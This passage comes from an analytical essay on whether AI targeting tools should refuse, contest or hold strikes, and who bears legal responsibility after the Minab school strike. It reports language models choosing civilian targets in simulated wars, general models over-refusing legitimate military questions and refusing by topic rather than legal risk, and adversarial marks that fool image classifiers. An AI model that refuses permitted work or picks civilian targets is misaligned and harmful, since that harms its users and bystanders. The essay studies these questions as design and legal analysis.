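A compulsory pause would stop a whole campaign after civilians had died, but software could also stop a single attack before it happened. The simplest proposal for doing this applies to missiles and bombs rather than planning tools. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, suggest fitting guided weapons with image recognition that aborts an ordered attack if a protected symbol, a protected site or a signal of surrender unexpectedly appears in the target area. They call this "minimally-just" AI because it enforces a few prohibitions and leaves every other judgement to people.

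### A weapon that aborts

People choose the target in the usual way and load its details into the weapon. As the weapon approaches, the sensor that guides it, called the seeker, sends images to recognition software. The weapon could also carry a list of hospitals, schools and religious sites and check its aim point against it. If the weapon detects a protected site that the planners did not expect, it abandons the strike, follows a preset failsafe and logs the event for later review. It can't pick another target, so a false alarm may waste the weapon or spare an enemy depot but can't start a new attack.

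The weapon does not abort for protected sites that the planners already know about. They may have concluded that a hospital has lost its protection, or that a red cross on the roof is fake, and they had more information and more time than a missile has in its last seconds. If the weapon aborted at every emblem, it would override those decisions. In the example of the clinic that an old record lists as an ammunition store, nobody expects a red cross, so the weapon would abort if it detected one.

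This would not help an unmarked clinic. It probably would not have helped the school in Minab either, because schools don't normally display an emblem, and a list copied from the US target database would have shown a military site there.

### Judging the whole attack

Galliott and Scholz contrast their weapon with the ethical governor, software that the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for armed robots that choose their own targets. The governor checks each decision to fire before the robot can act on it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes the two kinds of rule that control the robot. Prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking cultural property, come mainly from the law of war. Obligations, such as an order to destroy enemy convoys in a certain area, come from the mission's rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if the attack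 breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it.

The governor then searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm in proportion to the target's importance. In one simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, although the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi.

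Galliott and Scholz's weapon never makes that kind of trade-off. They argue that software which weighs one interest against another has more ways to introduce a fatal error, and that people who leave hard decisions to it may lose the skill to make them. Their first argument is persuasive when the records are wrong, because the extra reasoning would not correct them. If nothing in the robot's data marks the ammunition store as a clinic, the governor will protect the neighbours but leave out the patients, just as a damage estimate would.

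### From weapons to planning tools

The best reason for letting software decide alone is that there is no time to consult a person. A missile a few seconds from impact, for example, can only continue or abort. That reason doesn't apply to a planning tool, which usually has hours or days and can show its evidence to a person.

Arkin and colleagues wanted a person to be able to overrule even an armed robot's refusal to fire, but only with difficulty. The operator would see each rule that the attack appeared to break, with an explanation, and would have to tick them off one by one. Two people would then enter separate codes, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The system would immediately report the override to higher authorities and to lawyers. Stopping the robot from firing would take one person and no explanation. Arkin and colleagues also thought it might be wise to leave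 out the override that allows firing, so that the system could err only by not firing.

A planning tool could copy this asymmetry by letting any analyst place a hold but only a few people release one. But the second code is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the analyst's immediate superior probably relies on the same old record, has the same deadline, and so may add no new information. In the only experiment Arkin and colleagues report, a researcher played an untrained user to check that the right warnings appeared, which didn't test whether real users would heed them.

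### When should a machine decline an instruction?

Researchers call it intelligent disobedience when an assistant declines an instruction to serve the person's wider aims. The standard example is a guide dog that will not step into the road when a car is coming, whatever its handler says. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sets out five steps that a machine would need to go through. For the clinic, they might look like this:

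1. **Standing objectives.** The designers have given the tool a general rule against attacks on protected sites.
2. **Immediate objective.** The analyst wants to destroy the enemy's ammunition.
3. **Plan.** The analyst intends to do this by bombing the long, low building at the edge of the depot.
4. **Consistency check.** A health ministry list shows a clinic at that address, so the plan conflicts with the standing rule.
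5. **Mediation.** The tool asks for recent evidence, suggests another ammunition store in the depot, or declines to prepare the strike.

Refusal is only one possible outcome of the last step. Another building in the depot might serve the analyst's purpose just as well, and a tool that could suggest one would meet much less resistance than a tool that could only refuse.

The comparison with a guide dog also has limits. The dog can see a car that its handler can't, and it protects the person who gave the command. A targeting tool often has no better view of the building than the analyst, and it would protect strangers on the enemy's side at some disadvantage to its own users. Mirsky notes that machines that override people are most common in navigation, where the goals are clear and the sensor data reliable. In surgery or education, feedback is slow or sparse, and designers tend to make machines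 comply. Targeting is closer to surgery and education, because staff may never learn who was in a building. Mirsky recommends starting with fully cooperative settings such as guide robots, setting clear limits on what the machine may do, and leaving ultimate control with people.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the dog's choice as a mathematical game. A person proposes an action, and the machine carries it out or blocks it. The machine gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses a point for blocking a harmless one or carrying out a harmful one. Everything else scores zero. If a safe route to the person's goal exists, the best strategies for both players reach that goal.

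The game can also reach what Hornig and Mirsky call a "safety trap", in which no available action leads to the goal, the person keeps proposing harmful actions, and the machine earns points indefinitely for blocking them. An armed force could create a similar incentive if it judged a tool only by the wrongful strikes it prevented, because the supplier would then do best with a tool that blocked nearly everything.

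The machine in this game always knows which actions are harmful, but a targeting tool doesn't. Suppose that a flagged target has a probability *p* of being a protected site. With the game's scores, the average results are:

- Refuse: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1
- Proceed: −*p*

Refusing is better only if *p* is above one-third. In the earlier hypothetical example, 27 per cent of warnings were right, so refusing would average −0.46 points and proceeding −0.27. But these scores count a strike on a clinic as no worse than a missed depot. If the strike on the clinic counts ten times as much, proceeding averages −2.7, and refusing is better whenever *p* is above one-twelfth.

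A hold adds a third choice. If a reviewer always finds the right answer and the delay subtracts *d* points, the average score is *p* − *d*, or 0.27 − *d*. With either set of scores, holding beats both refusing and proceeding as long as the delay subtracts less than 0.54 points, about half the penalty for wrongly blocking a lawful target. Real reviewers make mistakes, which would shrink the advantage. Still, when there is time to check, automatic refusal would be better only if the reviewer were very poor.

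### Which refusals may a person overrule?

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine should never decline an instruction without giving its reasons. The user can then judge whether the machine is right, whether an override is possible, and what liability an override would bring. The paper also proposes which refusals a user may overrule. Its examples are mostly household robots and driverless taxis, so the targeting examples in this table are hypothetical.

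| Why the machine declines | May the user overrule it? | Example in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | The target has no coordinates |
| Danger to the user | Yes | The route exposes the aircrew to missiles |
| Danger to other people or surroundings | No | There are patients in the building |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | The mission would probably destroy the drone |
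| Illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes | Nobody has given a hospital the required warning |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | The request would interrupt more important work |

A strike on the clinic falls into two rows with opposite answers. The user may not insist on an action that endangers other people, but may insist on an illegal one after accepting liability. Slavkovik and colleagues rule out an override in the first case because bystanders, such as workers near an industrial robot, can't consent to the risk. Patients can't either. But the law of war accepts some incidental harm to civilians, so a tool that applied the first row strictly would block a large share of lawful attacks.

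The rule also depends on the machine being right about the danger. A guide robot can detect an approaching car fairly reliably. If only about a quarter of a targeting tool's warnings are right, a ban on overriding them would mostly protect depots wrongly flagged as protected sites.

For legal and ethical objections, Slavkovik and colleagues recommend that the user should have to answer the machine's reasons in a dialogue rather than just enter a password. This approach transfers better to targeting, where it would combine a contest with a hold. The tool would show its evidence, and the target would not move to the next step until someone with the right authority had replied.

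### Language models in simulated command

A simple rule could place a hold on every building that a health ministry lists as a hospital. A tool that refused strikes based on its own assessment of each case would need something closer to judgement, and designers would probably use a language model. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how three such models chose targets when put in command of a simulated war.

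Each simulation had six invented countries, all run by the same model, in a crisis that lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets and five on civilian ones, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Another five were on dual-use objects, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces and can be lawful targets. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, with ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

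| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 actions, so even Llama chose a civilian strike only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Its rate was still nearly four times Gemini's, a statistically significant difference. The differences in dual-use strikes were not significant, and the region had little effect. The models became more destructive as the crisis went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on a few historical cases, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

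Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human comparison group. The models are also old by now. The most worrying detail is that the list openly named the civilian targets, so a model that chose "Civilian Hospital" had not mistaken it for a military site.

Newer models do better on a different test. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 anonymised scenarios from wars since 1945 and checked their plans against the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92.0 per cent of the decisions that raised a legal constraint, and Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, complied in 31.0 per cent. Attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent of all violations. The models that broke the law most often also mentioned the relevant rule least often, so the main problem seems to have been that they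 failed to identify it.

Three language models assigned the scores, using checklists written by military lawyers. All three were also among the nine models tested, finishing first, second and fourth, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The results for small models are a clearer warning. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama 3.2 3B to run on less memory, its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. An armed force that tested a model in a data centre and then installed a compressed copy in the field would have to test the copy as well.

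### Does such judgement earn a power to refuse?

Models are good at refusing plainly illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts that openly asked for help violating the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98 per cent. Some gave detailed legal reasons, while others refused without explanation. The same paper calls these refusals fragile because they may not last through a long exchange or when a model works more independently.

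But a request to attack the clinic would look legal, because it would ask for a strike package for an ammunition store at certain coordinates. To object, the model would first have to find the health ministry list, which it could then show to a person. Good evidence should persuade a competent reviewer, and evidence too weak to do that is also too weak to justify a refusal that nobody can lift. Better models therefore strengthen the case for a hold at least as much as the case for a refusal.

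The best argument for refusal is that a careless reviewer, or one acting in bad faith, can release a hold. The commanders who reportedly bypassed alerts in their hurry before the Minab strike might have released a hold just as quickly. The argument is weaker if the armed force gives the power to release holds to somebody who has no targets to deliver. Refusal also won't stop a strike if everyone up the chain of command is determined to go ahead, since they can plan it in other software.

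General models also too often refuse the wrong scenarios. Li and colleagues found that all three commercial models refused scenarios connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in post-Soviet Eurasia, where the violence was similar. This pattern suggests that the refusals followed sensitive topics more than legal risk. But across all nine models, the ones that refused more often also tended to comply better with the law, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that refusals have nothing to do with legal compliance.

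FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), who develop models for military users, report in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that general models refused up to 98.2 per cent of realistic questions from US Army veterans. The researchers want military models to refuse nothing. A legal safeguard mixed in with refusals like these would probably not last long. A separate rule about protected sites, which users could read and test, would have a better chance of lasting.

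### Enemies who fake protection

If software stops strikes on hospitals, an enemy has a reason to make a depot look like one. Galliott and Scholz reply that staff can check a suspicious emblem with the Red Cross, and that surveillance may catch someone painting it. Their rule about unexpected sites also limits what the enemy gains. A newly painted red cross may turn away the first missile, but once staff establish that it is fake, they can mark it as expected for the next one, although the enemy may have emptied the depot by then.

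A subtler trick is to paint marks that fool software but mean nothing to people. In an experiment that Galliott and Scholz describe, marks that resembled ordinary wear made an image classifier misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign every time. When other researchers repeated the test with software that first had to find the sign in the picture, as a weapon's seeker would, it made no mistakes. This is only modestly reassuring, because the result is old and concerns road signs. Galliott and Scholz want the code and training images to be public so that many people can look for weaknesses, but enemies could look for them too.

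When a planning tool contests a strike or puts it on hold, the attacker only has to answer the objection or wait for a check. But if the tool refuses the strike, it keeps protecting the depot even after an analyst has proved the emblem false.

### Sites that have lost protection

A hospital that enemy troops are misusing is a harder case, because every sign that it is a hospital is genuine. To establish that an attack is lawful, the tool would need facts about the misuse and the warning to the hospital. Some of these facts may be in a secret report or known only to a commander.

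The tool can use a contest to request these facts, but the target still moves to the next stage if nobody supplies them. A hold stops the target there until a commander or military lawyer has confirmed the facts, much like the existing no-strike procedure. A refusal would block the lawful attack along with the unlawful ones. The designers could avoid this by having the software decide when a hospital has lost its protection, but they would then need something like Arkin's governor, with all its difficulties. Otherwise the staff would have to plan the attack by hand, without the tool's other checks, such as one that might have found a second clinic across the street.

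### Danger to troops

Troops under fire from a building can't wait for a legal review. But when gunmen are on a hospital's roof, the attacker still has to consider the patients inside. Galliott and Scholz therefore go too far when they argue that a weapon no longer needs its abort function once the target shoots at it, on the grounds that a humanitarian site would not behave that way.

A contest does the least harm when troops are under fire, since the crew can strike first and answer it later. A hold could get soldiers killed if the only person who can release it is asleep or out of contact. To prevent this, the hold could have the same exception for troops under fire as the no-strike procedure. Hurried staff might declare false emergencies, so the tool should log who used the exception and why. A refusal without this exception would force the troops to find a weapon outside the system while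 the enemy kept shooting, and adding the exception would turn the refusal into a hold.

Few of these emergencies would involve a planning tool, because they arise during missions, when crews talk to controllers by radio. When a building is on next week's target list, danger to troops is rarely a reason against holding the strike.

### Command authority

The argument from command authority is that commanders must have the final decision because they answer for the mission and their troops' lives. They may also have information the tool lacks. An armed force depends on people carrying out orders, and software that can block an order gives its designers a share of command without any of the responsibility. US doctrine already lets commanders overrule the intelligence agencies' doubts about a target.

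Commanders have no authority to attack a protected site, so a correct refusal takes no authority from them. But someone still has to decide whether the refusal is correct, and commanders claim that decision as theirs.

Arkin and colleagues make a better argument. Soldiers have to obey only lawful orders, and Arkin and colleagues give an "unequivocal yes" to the question of whether an autonomous weapon may likewise refuse an unethical one. But the military doctrine they cite also shows how narrow this is. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless the soldier knew it was unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense would have known. An order to bomb a working hospital full of patients would meet that standard, but an order questioned only because two databases disagree would not. By analogy, a tool might refuse a request that explicitly describes an unlawful attack, such as a strike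 on a hospital listed in the file as active and free of enemy troops. In less obvious cases, a soldier would normally ask a superior, and a tool that holds the strike does much the same.

A hold doesn't have to weaken command either. If a senior commander orders that no strike on a building on a hospital list may go forward without a lawyer's approval, the software is enforcing the commander's own order. Junior officers lose some discretion, as they already do when a headquarters restricts a target. Even a refusal can fit into the chain of command if a defence ministry imposes it and can lift it. A hold or refusal conflicts with command when it is imposed from outside the chain, and in that case only a contest leaves the decision with the commander.

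### The supplier's values

The most likely outsider is the company that supplies the model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the limits on Claude was a conflict of this kind. Many officers would object to a private company deciding which targets their country may attack, even if they shared its values. The company answers to its owners and customers, and it can change the model's behaviour in an update without the headquarters knowing.

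However, banning refusals would not keep the supplier's values out. None of the models in Drinkall's simulations had to refuse anything, yet Llama chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. Even a model that always complies has tendencies, which appear in the targets it suggests and how it ranks them.

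When the tool contests a strike, it presents the supplier's values as an argument that an officer can read and reject. When it holds a strike, those values can cause a delay, so the armed force should write the rule that triggers a hold and test it after every update. If the supplier controls a refusal, its values determine the final decision. The regional pattern that Li and colleagues found shows how arbitrary this could be, since the software might block a strike for a headquarters in the Middle East but allow a similar one for a headquarters in Eastern Europe.

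A supplier's veto has some merit when a government intends to break the law, because an outsider may then be the only one willing to object. But a supplier can object earlier and more openly by putting its limits in the contract or declining to sell. The armed force then knows before a war what the software will not do. If it finds out only when a strike package fails to appear, the staff will have to improvise, probably with fewer checks than usual.

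## Who is responsible when a warning is missing, ignored or overruled?

A supplier that leaves the final decision to the armed force will usually expect the armed force to take the blame for mistakes. People who worked on the target may also feel that a mistake was somebody else's. This is called responsibility diffusion, where a decision is spread over so many people and systems that no one feels responsible for it or can be held responsible. A warning can counter this by requiring one person to respond to it, but it can also make it easier for everyone else to blame that person.

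### Six defences for one mistake

Suppose US forces bomb the long, low building that an old record lists as an ammunition store, and it turns out to be a clinic. At least six people or organisations have handled the target, and each has a plausible defence.

| Who | What they did | What they could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Kept the record of the building | Nobody reported that its use had changed |
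| Analyst | Built the target folder | The official record said "ammunition store" |
| Software maker | Supplied the program that ranked the target | The customer provided the data |
| Targeting officer | Turned the folder into coordinates and a plan | Analysts had already identified the building |
| Lawyer | Checked the target against the law | An ammunition store is a lawful target |
| Commander | Approved the strike | The staff and the lawyer had raised no objection |

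All six statements could be true. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes Oona Hathaway of Yale and Azmat Khan of Columbia on how this happens even without AI. The person who estimates casualties feels that the commander demanded an unrealistic figure, the commander believes the information was good, and everyone blames the intelligence. AI adds more people, such as those who label training data and test the software, and makes their errors harder to tell apart.

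Palantir's response to the Minab strike shows a gap between two of these roles. The company denies that it was responsible for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. That is reasonable for the database, since the Defense Intelligence Agency maintained it and Maven could not correct it. But some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and Bloomberg found that some trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes. If the agency expects the command to check a record, the command expects the software to, and the supplier expects the customer to, nobody checks it. Just Security adds that software may give an old label a "false aura of analytical confidence" by passing it on.

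Lawyers also speak of a responsibility gap, in which an attack has the outward features of a war crime but no court could convict anyone, because nobody had enough control, intent or knowledge. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that this gap already exists whenever a soldier honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, so AI is a concern only if it widens the gap. Bo accepts that the gap is old but thinks it is avoidable, because it exists partly due to the law's focus on intended harm and partly due to governments' lack of will to pursue unintended harm. With decision-support tools, a person still approves each attack, so the gap should be narrower than with autonomous weapons, but it can still be wide if that person knows very little about the target.

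### What somebody would have to prove

Five legal standards could apply to the strike on the clinic, and they differ mainly in what the responsible person must have known.

| Standard | Who answers | What must be shown |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke the law |
| War crime, Rome Statute | An individual | Intent and knowledge |
| War crime, wider view | An individual | Intent or recklessness |
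| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed a crime that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish |
| Dereliction of duty, US military law | A service member | A known duty, or one the person should have known, and a wilful or negligent failure to perform it |

A state can be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, explains that a government that violates the laws of war must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, adds that the United States has instead made payments without admitting wrongdoing. A missing warning is a poor excuse for a state, because the state chose the software and cannot pass its legal duties to a supplier. The United States has a possible defence, because it considers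 a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful to be enough. The dispute would then be about whether it was reasonable to rely on such an old record.

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires more to convict an individual. Article 30 normally requires intent and knowledge, and defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who sincerely believes that a clinic is an ammunition store lacks that knowledge, even if the belief is careless. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts much of its substance as customary law.

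Many international lawyers think that recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, is also enough for a war crime. Kumar cites the International Committee of the Red Cross and a 2003 judgment of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. She also quotes the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese's example of someone who shells a town at a high risk of killing civilians, without meaning to kill them. But in US military law, "willfully" generally means deliberately. Cox (2020), a retired US Army lawyer, argues in *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* that recklessness should not count.

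Command responsibility is harder to apply than it looks. Just Security describes the test as whether a commander knew of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. Article 28 applies that test to civilian superiors, such as a defence secretary. Military commanders can be liable if they should have known. Even this lower standard may not be enough to hold a commander responsible, because commanders answer for crimes their subordinates committed, and if every subordinate made an honest mistake, there may be no crime.

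Just Security therefore considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, the most realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to prove only that a particular person had a duty to check or update the record and neglected that duty, not that anyone meant to hit a civilian building. The code covers service members, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency or an engineer at Palantir.

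Past cases suggest prosecutions would be rare. After the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. According to Kumar, the military imposed minimal discipline and said that the label "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

### When no warning came

An officer who received no warning about the clinic will say there was no reason to doubt the target. The strength of this defence depends on what the officer knew about the tool. An officer who knows that the software has not compared old and new images cannot treat the lack of a warning as a check on the target.

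The supplier has to tell the armed force what the warning function can and can't find. The office that configures the software has to know which checks are switched on and which data they use, and tell the analysts. Testers have to report how often the tool misses protected sites. The commander has to know enough to decide which checks people must still do themselves.

Suppose the supplier tells the configuration office that the document search does not cover Persian sources, but the office never tells the analysts. The office is then mainly at fault. If the supplier had hidden the limit, the supplier would be mainly at fault. If the analysts' screen showed the limit but their superiors gave them no time to search by hand, most of the blame belongs to the superiors.

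Criminal law works poorly when knowledge is divided between people. The supplier's engineer knows that the search is incomplete but has never heard of this building, while the analyst knows about the building but not the incomplete search. Neither has the knowledge the Rome Statute requires, and their combined knowledge does not make either of them guilty. Dereliction is easier to establish if somebody had a clear duty to find out what the tool had not checked.

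Just Security proposes creating such a duty by requiring commanders to sign a statement before their command uses a targeting system. The statement would confirm that testers had validated the system for the civilians and aid groups in the region, so the commander could no longer say that validation was the supplier's job. But a commander can't judge an algorithm unaided, so the signature would mean little without test results that show the miss rate and list the sources left out.

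Requiring more people to approve a target helps less if they all rely on the same old record. US forces already include lawyers in the targeting process, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on that record would not have found the error at Minab.

### When someone ignored a warning

A log can show that a warning appeared on an officer's screen, and perhaps that the officer opened it, but not that the officer understood it. Investigators would need to know how long the warning was open, what it contained, and what the officer did next.

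Even an officer who read the warning carefully may not have had knowledge in the Rome Statute's sense. In the earlier invented example, about 27 per cent of warnings were right. An officer who knew this figure would be aware of a serious risk that the building was protected, but not that it was protected. A warning that included photographs from last week of patients at the door would be much stronger evidence that the officer knew.

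An ignored warning matters more where recklessness is enough to establish responsibility. A 27 per cent chance of bombing a clinic is clearly a substantial risk. Whether taking that risk was justified depends on the alternatives. It is hard to justify if a half-hour check would have settled the question and the strike could have waited a day, but it might be justified if rockets were about to leave the site.

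General warnings raise a different problem, because they describe the whole list better than any single target. Suppose a commander approves 100 targets whose records all carry an alert about their age, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being protected. The commander can think of every individual strike as 98 per cent safe, but the chance of hitting at least one protected site is:

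1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = about 87 per cent

The commander can therefore be fairly sure that the list contains a mistake without knowing which target is wrong. It is unclear whether a court would accept this as knowledge about the particular building that turned out to be a clinic. It is better evidence of recklessness by the person who approved the whole list without checks, a decision that the analyst who prepared target number 63 did not make.

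CNN's account of Minab, in which senior commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence for speed, would fit this pattern. In a legal analysis published in March, before that account, Just Security considered command responsibility unlikely unless someone had specifically warned commanders about the misclassification, for instance after the first missile hit. An alert about a record's age is less specific than that. Still, if CNN's sources are right, the strike would be harder to describe as an error that nobody had reason to expect.

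### When someone overruled a warning with reasons

Suppose an officer overrules a warning about the clinic and writes: "Charity's website says the clinic closed in March. Drone video from Tuesday shows soldiers unloading crates." If the clinic had reopened on Wednesday, this note would protect the officer because it shows an honest attempt to verify the target, based on recent evidence that somebody else can check. Under the US Law of War Manual, commanders are judged by their good faith and the information available to them at the time, and the note keeps a record of both.

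A log entry that reads "Reviewed, proceed" proves that the officer saw the warning, so ignorance is no longer a defence, but it gives no evidence that anyone checked the site. A false reason is worse. If the officer cites drone video that the log shows nobody opened, the entry may become evidence of a cover-up.

A careful reviewer's record can also look bad in hindsight. In the earlier example, the tool gave 67 warnings, of which 18 were right. A reviewer who recognised 95 per cent of the protected sites would still wrongly release about one of those 18. After that strike, an investigator would find that the reviewer had overruled a correct warning. To judge the reviewer fairly, the investigator would also need to see the other 66 warnings, how often the tool was right, and how much time the reviewer had for each check.

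The record can also protect lower-ranking people. If an analyst agreed with the tool and asked for a delay but a superior went ahead anyway, the analyst can use the record as proof. The superior then has to explain the decision, including any pressure from higher up.

### Was the strike on Minab a war crime?

Just Security's March analysis found that the strike likely violated the duty to verify but doubted that it was a war crime. Nobody in the targeting process appeared to have known that the building was a school, so the strike fell well short of an intentional attack on a civilian object. In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, Boothby (2026) likewise thought that the strike appeared to have broken the rules, but that it would be the crime of attacking civilians or civilian objects only if someone had intentionally directed it at them with the necessary knowledge.

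The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran went further in September. It found "reasonable grounds" to treat the strike as a US war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians or civilian objects (A/HRC/63/61, para. 126, reproduced in Opinio Juris, *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis*, 2026). The mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself and had acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessness, and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). EconoTimes names a different crime, making a civilian object the object of an attack, but paragraph 126 does not use that description.

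Most of the disagreement is about law. The mission counts recklessness as enough, while Just Security applies the Rome Statute's requirement of intent and knowledge. They also consider different crimes. The Rome Statute has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so the mission's finding would not translate directly into a charge at the International Criminal Court. The word "indiscriminate" is surprising because the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* describes the school as the direct object of a precision strike. The word can still fit under Kumar's definition, which counts an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. But critics can reply that the attackers thought they were directing it at one.

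The mission's evidence also had limits. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair told the Council that investigators had interviewed 73 witnesses and studied satellite images, videos and documents, but had no access to Iran. Those interviews were for the whole report, which is mostly about repression by the Iranian government. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, as the Singapore broadcaster CNA reports.

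Paragraph 126 also names the United States rather than any person. A fact-finding body can conclude that a state's procedures were reckless as a whole, but a criminal court would need proof that a particular officer was aware of the risk and took it. This is hard to establish when the knowledge is spread over six roles.

Other lawyers are divided. A writer at Opinio Juris finds the mission's analysis unconvincing, but has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran have all committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. In an April letter published by Just Security, more than 100 international law experts said the strike was likely a violation, and could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless. *Yes, the Minab school case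 investigation is “complex”* (2026) criticises people who allege war crimes while key facts are missing.

On the public evidence, it is much easier to establish that the United States violated the law than that any individual committed a crime. The case for recklessness depends on what the alerts on this target looked like, who bypassed them, and whether the strike could have waited. The Pentagon could probably supply these facts. The military's own commander-directed investigation can lead to disciplinary action, but it may not settle whether anyone was criminally reckless, and Kumar doubts that it will even consider war crimes.

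### How responsibility changes behaviour

Warnings could reduce diffusion of responsibility mainly by requiring an answer from a named officer, which gives that officer a personal reason to look at the evidence. This works only if the officer has the time, information and authority to stop the strike. Otherwise the warning may shift blame to a junior person without making the site any safer.

Bo describes research on aircraft accidents which found that investigators and courts continued to focus on the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. The nearest human operator took the blame for failures of a system that other people had designed. A targeting analyst with 67 warnings and one shift to answer them could end up in the same position. The log would record that the analyst released the clinic in two minutes, but might not record that a senior commander had ordered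 1,000 strikes for that day.

Fear of blame can also make the answer a formality, as the stock phrases in hospital records suggest, or lead officers to drop any target with a warning, including the 49 lawful ones in the example. An armed force should expect officers to do this if it punishes every wrong release but never counts the targets they wrongly drop.

A headquarters can also avoid records of ignored warnings by making the tool less sensitive. In the earlier table, moving from the medium to the high threshold cut warnings from 67 to 22 but let six more protected sites through without one. If commanders can be punished only for ignoring risks they knew about, they have a reason to avoid being warned. Liability for recklessness and dereliction partly corrects this, because a commander can be at fault for reducing the tool's sensitivity despite a known risk.

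The supplier may have the opposite incentive. If it fears blame for missed sites, it can set the tool to warn about almost everything. At the very low threshold, the tool missed none of the 20 protected sites but gave 412 warnings. After a wrongful strike, the supplier could truthfully say that the software had warned the customer, even if nobody could have investigated so many warnings. A named official should therefore set the threshold, using written estimates of misses and false alarms, and record the decision.

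### Logs, names and disclosure

In a tamper-proof log, nobody can change an old entry without leaving a trace. One common method adds a short code to each entry, calculated from the entry's contents and the code before it. If somebody deletes a warning about the clinic, the codes after it no longer match. A person who controls the whole system could recalculate those codes, so an independent office, such as an inspector general, needs to receive copies of them as the log grows.

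To help an investigator, the log would have to cover more than the final click:

- the version of the software, its warning threshold and any change to either;
- the data sources it searched and the date of each;
- the exact warning on the screen, who received it and who opened it;
- the answer, the evidence behind it and the name of the person who released the target;
- the number of other warnings waiting and the deadline.

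This method would help most with disputes like the one over Minab, where CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts differ, because it would show whether Maven displayed an alert. But it only protects entries once they are made. It can't reveal a conversation that nobody logged, prove that an officer's stated reason was sincere, or stop a government from keeping the log secret. After a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, the Pentagon's inspector general cited confirmation bias but, according to Just Security, did not release the investigation report because it was classified.

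Naming a release authority identifies who had the power to let the strike go ahead. This makes it harder for six people to blame one another, but it should not excuse the other five. If the Defense Intelligence Agency ignored three requests to correct the clinic's record, the officer who released the target should not carry the agency's share of the blame. A fairer arrangement would also name the official responsible for the record, the one who accepted the software's limits and the one who set the pace of strikes. Each would then be responsible for what they controlled, which Bo thinks the law should aim for.

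Disclosure to Congress would bring in people outside the chain of command. Just Security proposes that the annual defence spending law require the Pentagon to disclose whether targeting algorithms were involved in incidents of civilian harm, and if so which ones and when, even if they only supported a human decision. A legal requirement would have more force than the letters members of Congress have sent so far. Representative Jason Crow, for example, wrote to Hegseth on 13 October asking for a publication date for the Minab inquiry by 26 October. EconoTimes reported on 23 October that the Pentagon had not announced one.

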